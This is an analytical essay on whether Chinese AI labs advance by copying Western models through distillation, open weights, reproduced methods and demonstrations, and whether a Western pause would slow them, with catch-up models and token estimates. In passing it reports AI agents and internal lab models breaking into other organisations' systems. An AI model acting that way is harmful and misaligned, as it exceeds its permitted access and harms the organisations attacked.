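# Whether Chinese AI progress depends on copying Western models, and what that means for a pause

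## The claim that a pause would slow rivals too

Large language models are programs that write text and code after training on very large amounts of both. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow some months behind. Since 2023 researchers have called for a pause, meaning a halt or slowdown in training more capable models so that work on safety can catch up. The heads of some of the American companies did the same in 2026. Critics object that only Western labs would pause and that China would then take the lead. One reply is that Chinese labs advance largely by learning from Western ones, so a Western pause would slow China as well.

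### The objection

The objection that slowing down would let China get ahead is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, told the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, an early example cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Prasad and Welch answered in *AI Race* that the United States had to compete. Members of Congress from both parties have made similar arguments. Critics of the race idea, writing in Lawfare, quote the Republican Ted Cruz on the need to "outrace" China and the Democrat Chuck Schumer on the military and economic cost of losing.

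The argument came back in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for "pacing the frontier". Their call followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

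On that reasoning, a nine-month pause uses up the whole lead. This is true only if Chinese labs keep their present speed while American labs make no progress. People who argue that a pause would slow rivals too dispute that assumption, but not the rest of the objection, which is that China may well refuse to pause and that it may matter a great deal who leads.

### From the slipstream to the water-skier

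Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made an early version of the reply in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, who also study Chinese AI. They argued that Chinese labs relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research from abroad. If innovation slowed elsewhere, Chinese work on language models would probably slow too, "like a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream".

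Their evidence came from the first wave of Chinese models. Chinese researchers had told them that the best domestic systems were two or three years behind, perhaps more. WuDao 2.0, a 2021 system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had made headlines for having ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but its makers reached that count by combining a series of models. The three authors found 17 Chinese models that used chips from the American firm NVIDIA and only three that used Chinese-made chips. They also gave reasons for Chinese weakness that have nothing to do with copying, including censorship rules and a slowing economy, and these don't show that a Western pause would slow Chinese labs.

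The article's claim that China is years behind is out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, has since found an average lag of seven months. A short lag still fits the image of China as a cyclist drafting behind the leader, since a cyclist who drafts well stays close. But it leaves much less room for error if the image is wrong.

In *The State of Chinese AI*, the essayist Gwern (2024) suggested that Chinese labs with plenty of talent might stay behind by choice, because repeating what others have achieved carries little risk. In his account, they kept "chasing Western taillights", cloning GPT-4's coding skills and then OpenAI's video generator Sora. He predicted that they would catch up with any given achievement, but that the leading edge would have moved by then. He presented this as an extreme case for the sake of argument and said he did not believe it too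 strongly.

By 2026 the discussion had shifted from published research to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard, and that Sacks took this as proof that the United States could not afford to slow down. MTS Live's *America First* pointed out that this conclusion conflicts with another popular belief, that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If they do, slowing the American models might slow everybody, and no treaty with Beijing would be necessary. *America First* also admitted that the evidence for the link was mostly "a few interesting tweets".

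In October 2026, an article from *The Economist*, carried by the Hindustan Times, cited unnamed experts who compared China to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The journalists themselves drew the political conclusion that if China is like a water-skier, "it might not overtake even a slowing towboat."

The two images imply different effects of a pause. If Chinese labs are like a cyclist in a slipstream, they would slow when the leader slows but keep moving, and might overtake. If they are like a water-skier, they would stop when the boat stops. Which image fits depends on how fast Chinese labs would improve with nothing new to copy, and neither image provides an estimate of that rate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the cycling image and prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation",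 because followers also gain from published techniques, cheaper training data and stolen secrets.

In Global Times' *Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception*, the director of a research institute at Fudan University rejected the comparison, asking why American companies don't all go to sleep if China would lose its momentum once America lay down. One reason is that those companies also compete with each other. The director's more serious claim is that innovation now comes from several centres at once. If that is right, China has its own source of progress.

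### How developers build a language model

Copying helps more at some stages of making a model than at others. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from much of the internet. The resulting model can continue a passage but is poor at following requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to reproduce worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL scales best where a computer can check the answer.

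American firms also devote more than half of their computing resources to RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the water-skier article in the Hindustan Times. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that developers of all major general-purpose models were using RL to improve reasoning.

A follower can avoid part of this cost through distillation, which means putting questions to a stronger model and training on its answers. The follower's choice of questions determines which skills it acquires, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. Developers everywhere also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation cannot replace every part of training. In a discussion that the Council on Foreign Relations published in the summer of 2026, one speaker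 wanted Washington to cut Chinese labs off from American computing power in order to obstruct the parts that distillation cannot replace.

Developers need compute, meaning chips and computing time, to train, test and run models. With more compute, a lab can train larger models, let them make more attempts in reinforcement learning, and run more experiments. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that experiments take up most of the compute budget at AI labs, and that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Copying is one possible explanation for why Chinese models are as good as they are despite this gap. Another is more efficient engineering. Analysts at Brookings write that Chinese companies have turned to algorithmic solutions because they lack chips.

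### The argument in steps

The reply compresses a chain of claims, and each link needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Chinese labs copy Western ones. They train on Western models' outputs, build on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and reproduce Western research.
2. Copying accounts for much of their speed.
3. They could not soon replace it with work of their own.
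4. A Western pause would cut off the supply of new things to copy.
5. Therefore Chinese labs would slow down too.

Records can largely settle whether the copying happens. They include logs of who queried which model, measurements of how closely two models' outputs resemble each other, and the labs' own technical papers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. As the newsletter AI Under Heaven notes, Anthropic has a stake in the issue because it wants Congress to outlaw the practice, but it is at least describing traffic on its own service.

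The share of Chinese speed that comes from copying is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe the same labs over the same months without copying. In one study that the Hindustan Times article cites, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. That is strong evidence that a weak model gains from a strong one's answers, but it doesn't show how much of a leading Chinese model's capability came from American models. To estimate that, researchers have to compare the capability gap with the gap in compute and ask what explains the difference.

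Evidence on whether Chinese labs could do without copying comes from what they have invented, the supply of chips, and the few cases in which a lab lost access to models or stopped copying them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the clearest such case. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other firms' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. The time labs would need to replace copying also matters. Labs that need two years would struggle during a six-month pause but might recover before the end of a five-year one.

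Whether a pause would cut off the supply of models to copy depends on how governments or companies design it. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on research inputs, such as a cap on compute, from rules that make labs hold finished models back for safety testing. A cap slows the frontier, while holding models back deprives followers of new models to learn from but lets the leaders' unreleased systems keep improving. Under either policy, followers could still learn from every model already on sale, and nobody can recall downloaded open weights. Any slowdown in China would therefore begin some time after the pause did.

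No frontier AI industry has ever paused, so the evidence that a pause would slow rivals too is indirect. It comes from economic theory about leaders and followers, earlier technologies such as the atomic bomb, and the judgement of specialists. Even if the claim is true, it does not fully answer the objection that China would take the lead, because Chinese labs improving at half their former speed would still eventually pass a frontier that had stopped moving. The claim answers that objection only if Chinese labs would stall near the frontier or the pause would end before they reached it.

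People who doubt this can still defend a slowdown. Parrack argues that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, so American labs could cut their research spending a long way and still match Chinese research. That argument would hold even if Chinese labs copied nothing. It supports slowing down while China catches up, but gives much less support for stopping research altogether.

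### Three kinds of dependence

"China depends on copying" can mean three things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

Saying that Chinese progress depends on copying can mean that copying saves money. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and other labs followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the compute of o1, though the o1 figure is speculative and some of the saving came from DeepSeek's own engineering. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical labs, one of which waits a few months and buys the same training datasets for a tenth of the price. That lab might have made the same progress even if it had paid full price.

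Dependence on copying can also mean that copying shortens the lag. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, estimates that without distillation the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double, and ChinaTalk arrives at a similar ratio. On these estimates, China would trail by a year or so instead of half a year. They don't measure how fast China would advance once America had stopped, though advocates of a pause sometimes cite them as if they showed that China would stop too.

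In the strongest sense, dependence on copying means that Chinese labs would stop advancing without a leader to copy. The water-skier image illustrates this sense, and the argument that a pause would slow rivals too needs something close to it to rule out a Chinese lead during a long pause. Ho's analysis partly supports it. He lists three ways for a lab short of compute to keep up: inventing better methods, replicating other labs' methods, and training on their models' outputs. He thinks only invention offers a chance of overtaking. But he adds that catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later, so years of successful copying could bring a lab close enough for its own inventions to put it ahead.

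Leaders also show followers what is worth attempting. AI Under Heaven cites an anonymous source who said that without the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. This is a single remark, but if it is true, a pause could not undo that influence, because DeepSeek's managers already know that language models work.

### Why the evidence is nearly all about China

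Discussion of a Western pause turns to China because hardly any other country is close enough to take the lead. An essay in American Affairs describes it as conventional wisdom that America has no peer competitor except China. A few years ago Britain and France could still hope to keep up, but frontier work now requires talent, data, energy and compute on a scale that only the United States and China can realistically assemble. Gwern was already asking in 2024 where the European, Japanese and South Korean work was.

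It is hard to generalize about followers from Chinese firms, because they share one government, one set of American export controls on chips and one fiercely competitive home market. The effects of being a follower are difficult to separate from the effects of being a Chinese company short of chips. Labs in Europe, Japan and South Korea can read the same papers, download the same open weights and buy access to the same American models, in most cases more easily than Chinese labs can, but they have not kept pace. So copying cannot be the whole explanation for China's position, and whatever else Chinese labs bring to the work would still be there during a pause.

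## How one lab's progress reaches another

A weaker lab can gain from a stronger one in four ways. It can train on the output of the stronger lab's models, start from weights that the lab has published, reproduce its methods, or learn from its success that something is possible. Training on a model's output requires access to that model, but a newspaper report is enough to show that something is possible. A pause would therefore close some of these routes sooner than others.

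### Training on a stronger model's output

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer what a large model had learned to a small one that was cheap enough to run for many users. They saw that the probabilities a large model gives to wrong answers carry information. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* gives the example of a model that assigns a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. A small model trained on these probabilities, instead of only the label "dog", learns that dogs look a lot like cats and very little like cars.

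A model arrives at such a list by computing a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$ and then converting the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$, known as the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it evens the probabilities out. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Chances that small have almost no effect on training. At a temperature of 20, however, the 3 gets about half the weight of the 2, and the 7 about a third. Teacher and student both run at the raised temperature, and training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

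$$L = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; \lambda \log \hat{q}_c$$

Here $p_i$ are the teacher's probabilities and $q_i$ the student's. The first term is smallest when the two lists match. The second term, which a lab can add when it knows the correct answer $c$, rewards the student for the probability $\hat{q}_c$ it gives $c$ at normal temperature. This term worked best with a small weight $\lambda$. The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in proportion, because a higher temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student. In one test, researchers trained a student this way without any 3s, yet it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one number in the model.

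A language model chooses among tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a list of probabilities for every token it writes. A lab that owns the teacher can use all of those lists. A customer of a commercial model usually receives only the finished text. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on building a language model for statistics, gives this as the reason why its team trained on the teacher's answers instead. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a paper on machine translation, had already used that approach, sometimes mixing the teacher's sentences with the original training data. With a question $x$ and a teacher's answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the student minimises

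$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is ordinary SFT, except that another model wrote the examples. At each step the student sees only the token the teacher picked, not the probabilities it gave the alternatives, so it learns less from each example and needs more of them. American companies mean this method when they accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name.

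A lab can use a stronger model's output at every stage of training. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four uses: writing synthetic examples, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning data and grading. In pre-training, the stronger model can write extra text or remove duplicates and errors from text the lab has collected. Lambert thinks that most distillation is this kind of processing. DeepSeek, however, says it trained the base model beneath R1, its first well-known reasoning model, only on web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes that statement but gives the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

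Teacher output matters most in supervised fine-tuning, according to Lambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. The most valuable examples include the teacher's reasoning trace, because answers alone are very hard to train on. DeepSeek turned a base model into a competent reasoner by fine-tuning it on about 600,000 reasoning examples from one of its own partly trained models and 200,000 others, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Epoch AI suggests that companies such as OpenAI keep their traces secret because they are so useful for training. Lambert expects the largest benefit when a lab enters a field where it is weak, such as the research-level physics problems on which American models are far ahead. Even then, he says, a first set of examples is only the start of a long process.

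In RL the student has to learn from its own attempts, so a lab can't substitute the teacher's. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing time in RL, and the follower has to provide that computing itself. But a stronger model can still set the tasks and grade the results. A computer can easily check a sum, but judging whether a program still works after a model has translated it into another language takes a capable grader, as CNAS points out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese labs using Claude models for both purposes. Lambert doubts that the grading achieved much, because graders are unreliable, the strongest models cost too much to use at that scale, and Anthropic reported only about 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, the lab it linked to grading.

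Labs have also returned to the 2015 method, using their own models as teachers. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), skills a model gains in one round of RL tend to fade in the next, so many labs now train a separate specialist for each field. A single student then writes its own answers while the specialists score every token. Since the lab owns all the models, it can compare their full probabilities. DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 both use versions of this technique, and the teachers are usually the same size as the student. A Western pause would not affect this kind of distillation.

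### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

The most widely quoted figure for copying is the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic says three Chinese labs had with Claude. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion in all. Epoch AI multiplies R1's 800,000 SFT examples by about 8,000 tokens each to get 6.4 billion. On those figures, the exchanges contained 23 to 63 times as much text as R1's whole SFT set. A later Epoch AI essay assumes about 5,000 tokens per example, which lowers the R1 figure to 4 billion and raises the ratio.

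| Text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude | 130–325 |
| Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges | 34–85 |
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges | 1.5–4 |
| SFT set of Olmo 3, an American open model | 20 |
| SFT set of DeepSeek-R1 | 4–6.4 |
| DeepSeek's own model's attempts in the first RL phase for R1 | about 2,000 |
| Pre-training data of DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 | 14,800 |

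CNAS writes that even divided among the three labs, the text would exceed R1's SFT set "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each lab 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude, but the actual split was very uneven. DeepSeek's share comes to less than R1's SFT set. MiniMax's share was 20 to 50 times the size of that set, which was enough text to change how its next model behaved.

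The table also shows that SFT is a small part of the total work. By an Epoch AI estimate that could be double the true figure, DeepSeek's model wrote roughly 2 trillion tokens during the first phase of RL, 5 to 13 times as much text as all the exchanges with Claude. The comparison may already be out of date, though, because Anthropic later counted 180 million messages in five months. If each message were as long as one of Lambert's exchanges, they would total 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens.

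Token counts are a crude guide. Some of the exchanges produced grades or tasks rather than worked answers, and researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's output makes a student model worse. Lambert says this much text could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training but doesn't consider it crucial to what the Chinese labs achieved there.

A Western pause would cut off new teacher models, but followers would keep the existing ones and the text they had already collected. Lambert also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Two open projects that published their SFT data, OpenThoughts and Olmo, struggled to switch to the strongest models, and a smaller model often worked better. If that holds in Chinese labs, losing the newest Western model would set them back less than its benchmark scores suggest. The setback would be greater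 in fields where only the newest model is any good.

### Starting from open weights

A lab that downloads a model's weights can skip pre-training and begin with fine-tuning or RL. Epoch AI puts the computing cost of pre-training DeepSeek-R1's base model at about $5 million and the later training at about $1 million, not counting experiments and salaries. A follower that began with an equally good open model would avoid about five sixths of the cost of the final training runs. Open weights also make distillation more effective, since anyone who runs the model can see its probabilities and use the 2015 objective.

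Developers often combine weights from one lab with text from another. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned small models from Alibaba and Meta on reasoning text written by R1. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* notes that DeepSeek also released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train on its output. What one Chinese lab learns from an American model can therefore spread to other Chinese labs, which CNAS counts among the dangers of distillation.

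Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that American companies have lost their lead in open models to Chinese companies, and that even major American firms now run Chinese models on their own servers. So a Western pause would deprive the leading Chinese labs of very little through this channel. Western open models would stop improving, but Chinese labs already have better ones of their own, as well as the copies of Meta's Llama that some have used.

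### Reproducing methods

A lab can read how a rival built a model, or work it out from hints, and then build its own. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) traces how nine models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 came about. According to a summary by Rethink Priorities, the research group that published the study, DeepMind produced a better model within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. Deliberate attempts to replicate GPT-3 did not succeed until 23 months after the paper, when Meta released an equally good model that others could download. A shortage of compute held many developers back.

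Cottier (2022) argues in *Publication decisions for large language models, and their impacts* that published details of algorithms and training settings help followers more than published code, data or even finished models. Leading labs use a great deal of compute trying many settings to find good ones. A follower that reads those settings in a paper doesn't have to repeat the search.

A lab can also reproduce much of another's progress with very little information. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics built a rival within seven months, knowing only the general design. Their version scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for the original, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek matched the benchmark results of OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI hid the model's reasoning traces. DeepSeek then published its own training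 recipe, which other labs could follow.

Ho, at Epoch AI, doubts that reproduction can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy other labs' results. American labs also read Chinese papers, so ideas travel in both directions.

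In a pause, published papers would remain available, and researchers who changed jobs would still take their knowledge with them. Followers would stop getting new evidence about what works at large scale, which only labs with a great deal of compute can produce. Under a limit on large training runs, university groups and the labs themselves could still publish smaller experiments. The flow of knowledge through papers and job changes would shrink slowly, unless the pause also covered research.

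### Learning that something is possible

Knowing that a rival has succeeded helps a lab even if it has no idea how the rival did it. sriramk's blog post *Model capabilities and four minute mile* compares AI labs to runners. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in 1954, and five more runners did it in the next two years. A lab that knows a method exists can put money and staff into finding it with much less fear of wasting them. Similarly, Cottier found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up work on similar models.

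This effect is hard to separate from other explanations. The same blog post also attributes the closeness of rival models to fierce competition, a shared pool of ideas and similar access to money and chips. Some labs may have been working on reasoning models before OpenAI announced o1, and their models would have arrived soon afterwards even without any signal. The more that shared ideas explain how quickly rivals followed, the less a pause would slow them.

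Nobody can withdraw a demonstration, so a pause would cost Chinese labs only the advance notice of whatever comes next.

### Halting training compared with holding models back

A halt in training and a halt in releases would affect the four channels differently.

| Channel | Labs halt training | Labs train but release nothing new |
|---|---|---|
| Output of stronger models | New teachers appear until labs have released the models they had already finished | No new teachers from the first day |
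| Open weights | The same, for Western weights | No new Western weights from the first day |
| Methods | Findings from large training runs stop; smaller studies can go on | Labs keep making discoveries, which can spread through papers, conversation and job moves |
| Knowing what is possible | No new demonstrations once finished work is out | Any announced result is a new demonstration |

A halt in training would take time to affect follower labs, because leading labs finish models before they announce them. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. If leading labs released these finished models during a halt, followers would keep getting new models to learn from for months.

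If labs instead kept their best models unreleased, a Chinese lab might match every model on the market and still be far behind the best one. Withholding models protects an American lead better than pausing training does, but it does less for people who want a pause because they fear what more capable models might do inside the companies that build them.

A rule against releasing the strongest models would also leave a gap, because American labs already use internal-only models to write training data for the ones they sell. Unless the rule also covered models trained this way, a lab could keep selling small models improved with the hidden model's output, and followers could train on the output of those small models. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon stop selling developers access to its models, because that business is too important.

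The closest thing to a real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, both companies paused training on their new models but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause. Interruptions that short would hardly affect any of the four channels, because followers still had months of released work to absorb.

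## What a follower does when the leader stops

Economists have modelled how followers catch up with leaders since the 1960s, mostly to explain why poorer countries sometimes grow faster than rich ones. The leader in these models usually keeps advancing, but setting its growth to zero turns them into models of a pause. The follower's progress then depends heavily on its own rate, meaning how fast it would improve with nothing new to copy.

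### Catch-up among farmers and countries

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from American agriculture. Farmers with more schooling adopted new techniques early, while less educated farmers sensibly waited until a neighbour had shown that a technique was profitable. To describe this, Nelson and Phelps separated the best technology anyone knows, $T$, from the technology in use, $A$, and assumed that $T$ grows at a constant rate.

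They offered two versions of how $A$ follows $T$. In the first, practice trails knowledge by a fixed number of years, which is smaller where people have more education. In the second, which they thought somewhat more realistic, practice improves in proportion to its distance from the frontier:

$$\dot A(t) = \phi\,[T(t) - A(t)]$$

$\dot A$ is the speed of improvement, and $\phi$ is a number that rises with education. A follower far behind the frontier improves quickly because it has a lot to adopt, and it slows down as it gets closer. In the long run it grows as fast as the frontier and stays a constant relative distance behind. More schooling shortens that distance but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

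Both versions produce a steady lag, but they imply different things about a pause. Under the first, a follower seven months behind would continue at full speed for seven months and then stop, level with the leader. Under the second, it would slow down from the start, and the gap would shrink towards zero without ever closing. The follower never overtakes in either version, because both assume, like the newspaper's water-skier comparison, that all new knowledge comes from the frontier.

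Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, gave followers an own rate as well. In their version the productivity $A_i$ of country $i$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot A_i}{A_i} = g_i + c_i\left(\frac{A_m}{A_i} - 1\right)$$

where $A_m$ is the leader's productivity, $g_i$ is the growth that the country would manage alone, and $c_i$ measures how well it absorbs what the leader already knows. The leader is the country with the highest own rate, $g_m$. Each follower drops back until the pull of the gap makes up for its own slower innovation. That happens when the gap, $A_m/A_i - 1$, equals $(g_m - g_i)/c_i$. From then on everyone grows at the leader's pace. A country with a low own rate can therefore trail at exactly the same distance as a more inventive one, provided it is better at absorbing.

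Benhabib and Spiegel compared a family of such models with the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. The best fit was a variant in which catching up also becomes harder when the leader is very far ahead. This variant identified 27 countries with too little schooling to keep pace, and 22 of them did fall further behind the United States, although Benhabib and Spiegel don't regard this as a formal test. For a follower only months behind, the gap is so small that the variant gives almost the same result as the model without this added difficulty.

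More relevant here, the data poorly constrained the rate at which a country innovates on its own. In the first estimate, schooling had a negative effect on a country's own innovation, which Benhabib and Spiegel call implausible, though the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It turned positive only after they dropped a constant term from the equation. If 35 years of growth data from 84 countries leave this rate so uncertain, a few years of AI benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal it.

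### Why followers slow down as they get close

A follower slows down near the frontier partly because copying gets more expensive. In the model in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995), discoveries in the leading economies drive growth everywhere in the long run. Followers catch up because copying costs less than inventing, but only over a certain range. The cost of copying rises as they get closer to the leaders, so their growth slows.

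In a pause the leader produces nothing new to copy, so copying gets steadily more expensive as the follower catches up. At some point inventing becomes the cheaper way to improve, but the follower may not be good at it. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) argues that adopting and inventing suit different kinds of organisation. Countries far from the frontier can grow by investing heavily through the firms and managers they already have. Innovation depends more on picking the most skilled people and firms, so economies nearer the frontier switch to a strategy based on selecting them.

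Some followers never switch strategies. In the 2002 working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues find that societies stuck with the older strategy fail to reach the frontier, and that the people who profit from it may bribe politicians to keep it going. An AI lab can reorganise itself much faster than the national economies they study, but being good at following is still weak evidence about whether a lab would be good at leading.

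### A frozen leader in numbers

A small model based loosely on Benhabib and Spiegel's shows how much the follower's own rate of progress matters. The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast, and were chosen to be roughly the right size.

The unit is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Suppose that the leader gains $r = 15$ points a year. This is a round number near the recent pace of about 17 points a year, based on the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (130) and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 (154). Suppose also that the follower trails by a steady $G = 7.5$ points, which is six months of the leader's progress and close to the seven-month average lag for Chinese models.

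The follower's speed has two parts, its own rate $g$ and a contribution from copying that is proportional to the gap:

$$\text{speed} = g + k \times \text{gap}$$

While the gap is steady, the follower must be moving as fast as the leader, so $15 = g + 7.5k$. In general,

$$k = \frac{r - g}{G}$$

Now the leader freezes. In the first weeks the follower hardly slows at all, because the gap, and with it the supply of things to copy, is almost as large as before. As the gap closes, the follower's speed after $t$ years is $r e^{-kt}$, and the remaining gap is $(r e^{-kt} - g)/k$. The gap reaches zero when the speed has fallen to $g$, which takes

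$$t = \frac{G \ln(r/g)}{r - g} \text{ years}$$

From then on the follower has nothing left to copy and improves at $g$.

| Own rate (points a year) | Strength of copying, $k$ | Gap left after 6 months | Draws level after | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 6 months | 22 | 67 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 8 months | 10 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 12 months | 3 | 12 |
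| 0 | 2 | 2.8 | never | none (0.1 behind) | none |

The first row describes a follower that gains nothing from copying, and the last row describes one whose progress comes entirely from copying. Reducing the follower's own rate from 15 points a year to 3 delays its catching up only from six months to twelve, but shrinks its lead after two years from 22 points to 3. At the leader's old pace, 22 points is a year and a half of progress and 3 points is less than three months.

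Even the completely dependent follower closes all but one point of the gap within a year, and after two years the remaining gap is too small to notice outside benchmark scores. A pause lasting a year or more would therefore erase nearly all of the measured US lead in every row of the table. Dependence on copying limits how far China could go after catching up.

The follower's own rate therefore matters more the longer the pause lasts. The best and worst rows differ by less than 3 points after six months, but by 67 points after five years, which is several times the current gap between the two countries. If the leader resumes at its old speed after a six-month pause, the gap reopens wherever copying contributes to the follower's progress. With an own rate of 3, the leader would be about 6.5 points ahead a year after restarting. With an own rate of 15, the leader would not regain its lead,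 because the follower was never relying on copying.

"Pacing the frontier" suggests a slowdown more than a freeze, and the two have different effects. If the leader halves its speed to 7.5 points a year, a follower whose own rate is 3 settles 2.8 points behind, which is four and a half months at the new pace. A follower whose own rate is 7.5 creeps up on the leader but doesn't pass it, and one whose own rate is 15 passes it after a year. To keep its lead indefinitely, the leader has to move at least as fast as the follower's own rate. Anyone deciding how far a frontier lab can safely slow down needs an estimate of that rate above all.

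The calculation leaves out what the old leader does after the follower passes it. A lab that had paused training could study the new leader's models and papers, then copy from them when it restarted. So a lead won during a pause might not last as long as the table implies, unless the follower stopped publishing once it was in front.

### Why the lag does not reveal the own rate

Before the freeze, all four followers in the table trail the leader by 7.5 points and improve by 15 points a year. A steady lag determines only $(r - g)/k$, so any own rate between 0 and 15 points a year fits, given the right strength of copying. The measured lag of Chinese models is therefore compatible with a follower that would stop with the leader and with one that would overtake it.

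Estimates of what distillation contributes have the same limitation. Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation concerns $k$, not the own rate. In the model, halving $k$ doubles the steady gap at any own rate, except in the first row, where there is no copying.

In principle, changes in the leader's speed could separate the two numbers. If the leader accelerated from 15 to 20 points a year and nothing else changed, the gap would eventually widen by 5 points for a follower that would gain 7.5 points a year on its own, by 3.1 for one that would gain 3, and by 2.5 for one that would gain none. The index isn't precise enough to distinguish these cases. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a score of 145, with a range of 143 to 147, and the range for Gemini 3 Pro is almost 8 points wide. The followers would also have to keep their methods and chip supply unchanged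 while the leader accelerated, which no real lab does.

A follower may choose to lag. *Catch-Up and Fall-Back Through Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2012) models followers that decide how much to spend on inventing and how much on imitating. Imitation yields more the further behind a follower is, so some do best by staying below the frontier, and some that start close to it let themselves fall back. Gwern has suggested that capable Chinese labs might likewise prefer to stay behind. If he is right, their lag makes them look less capable of working alone than they are, because a lab that finds copying cheaper has no reason to show what it could invent.

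### When the own rate changes

The table assumes that the own rate stays the same during a pause. It probably wouldn't, and the likely changes run in both directions.

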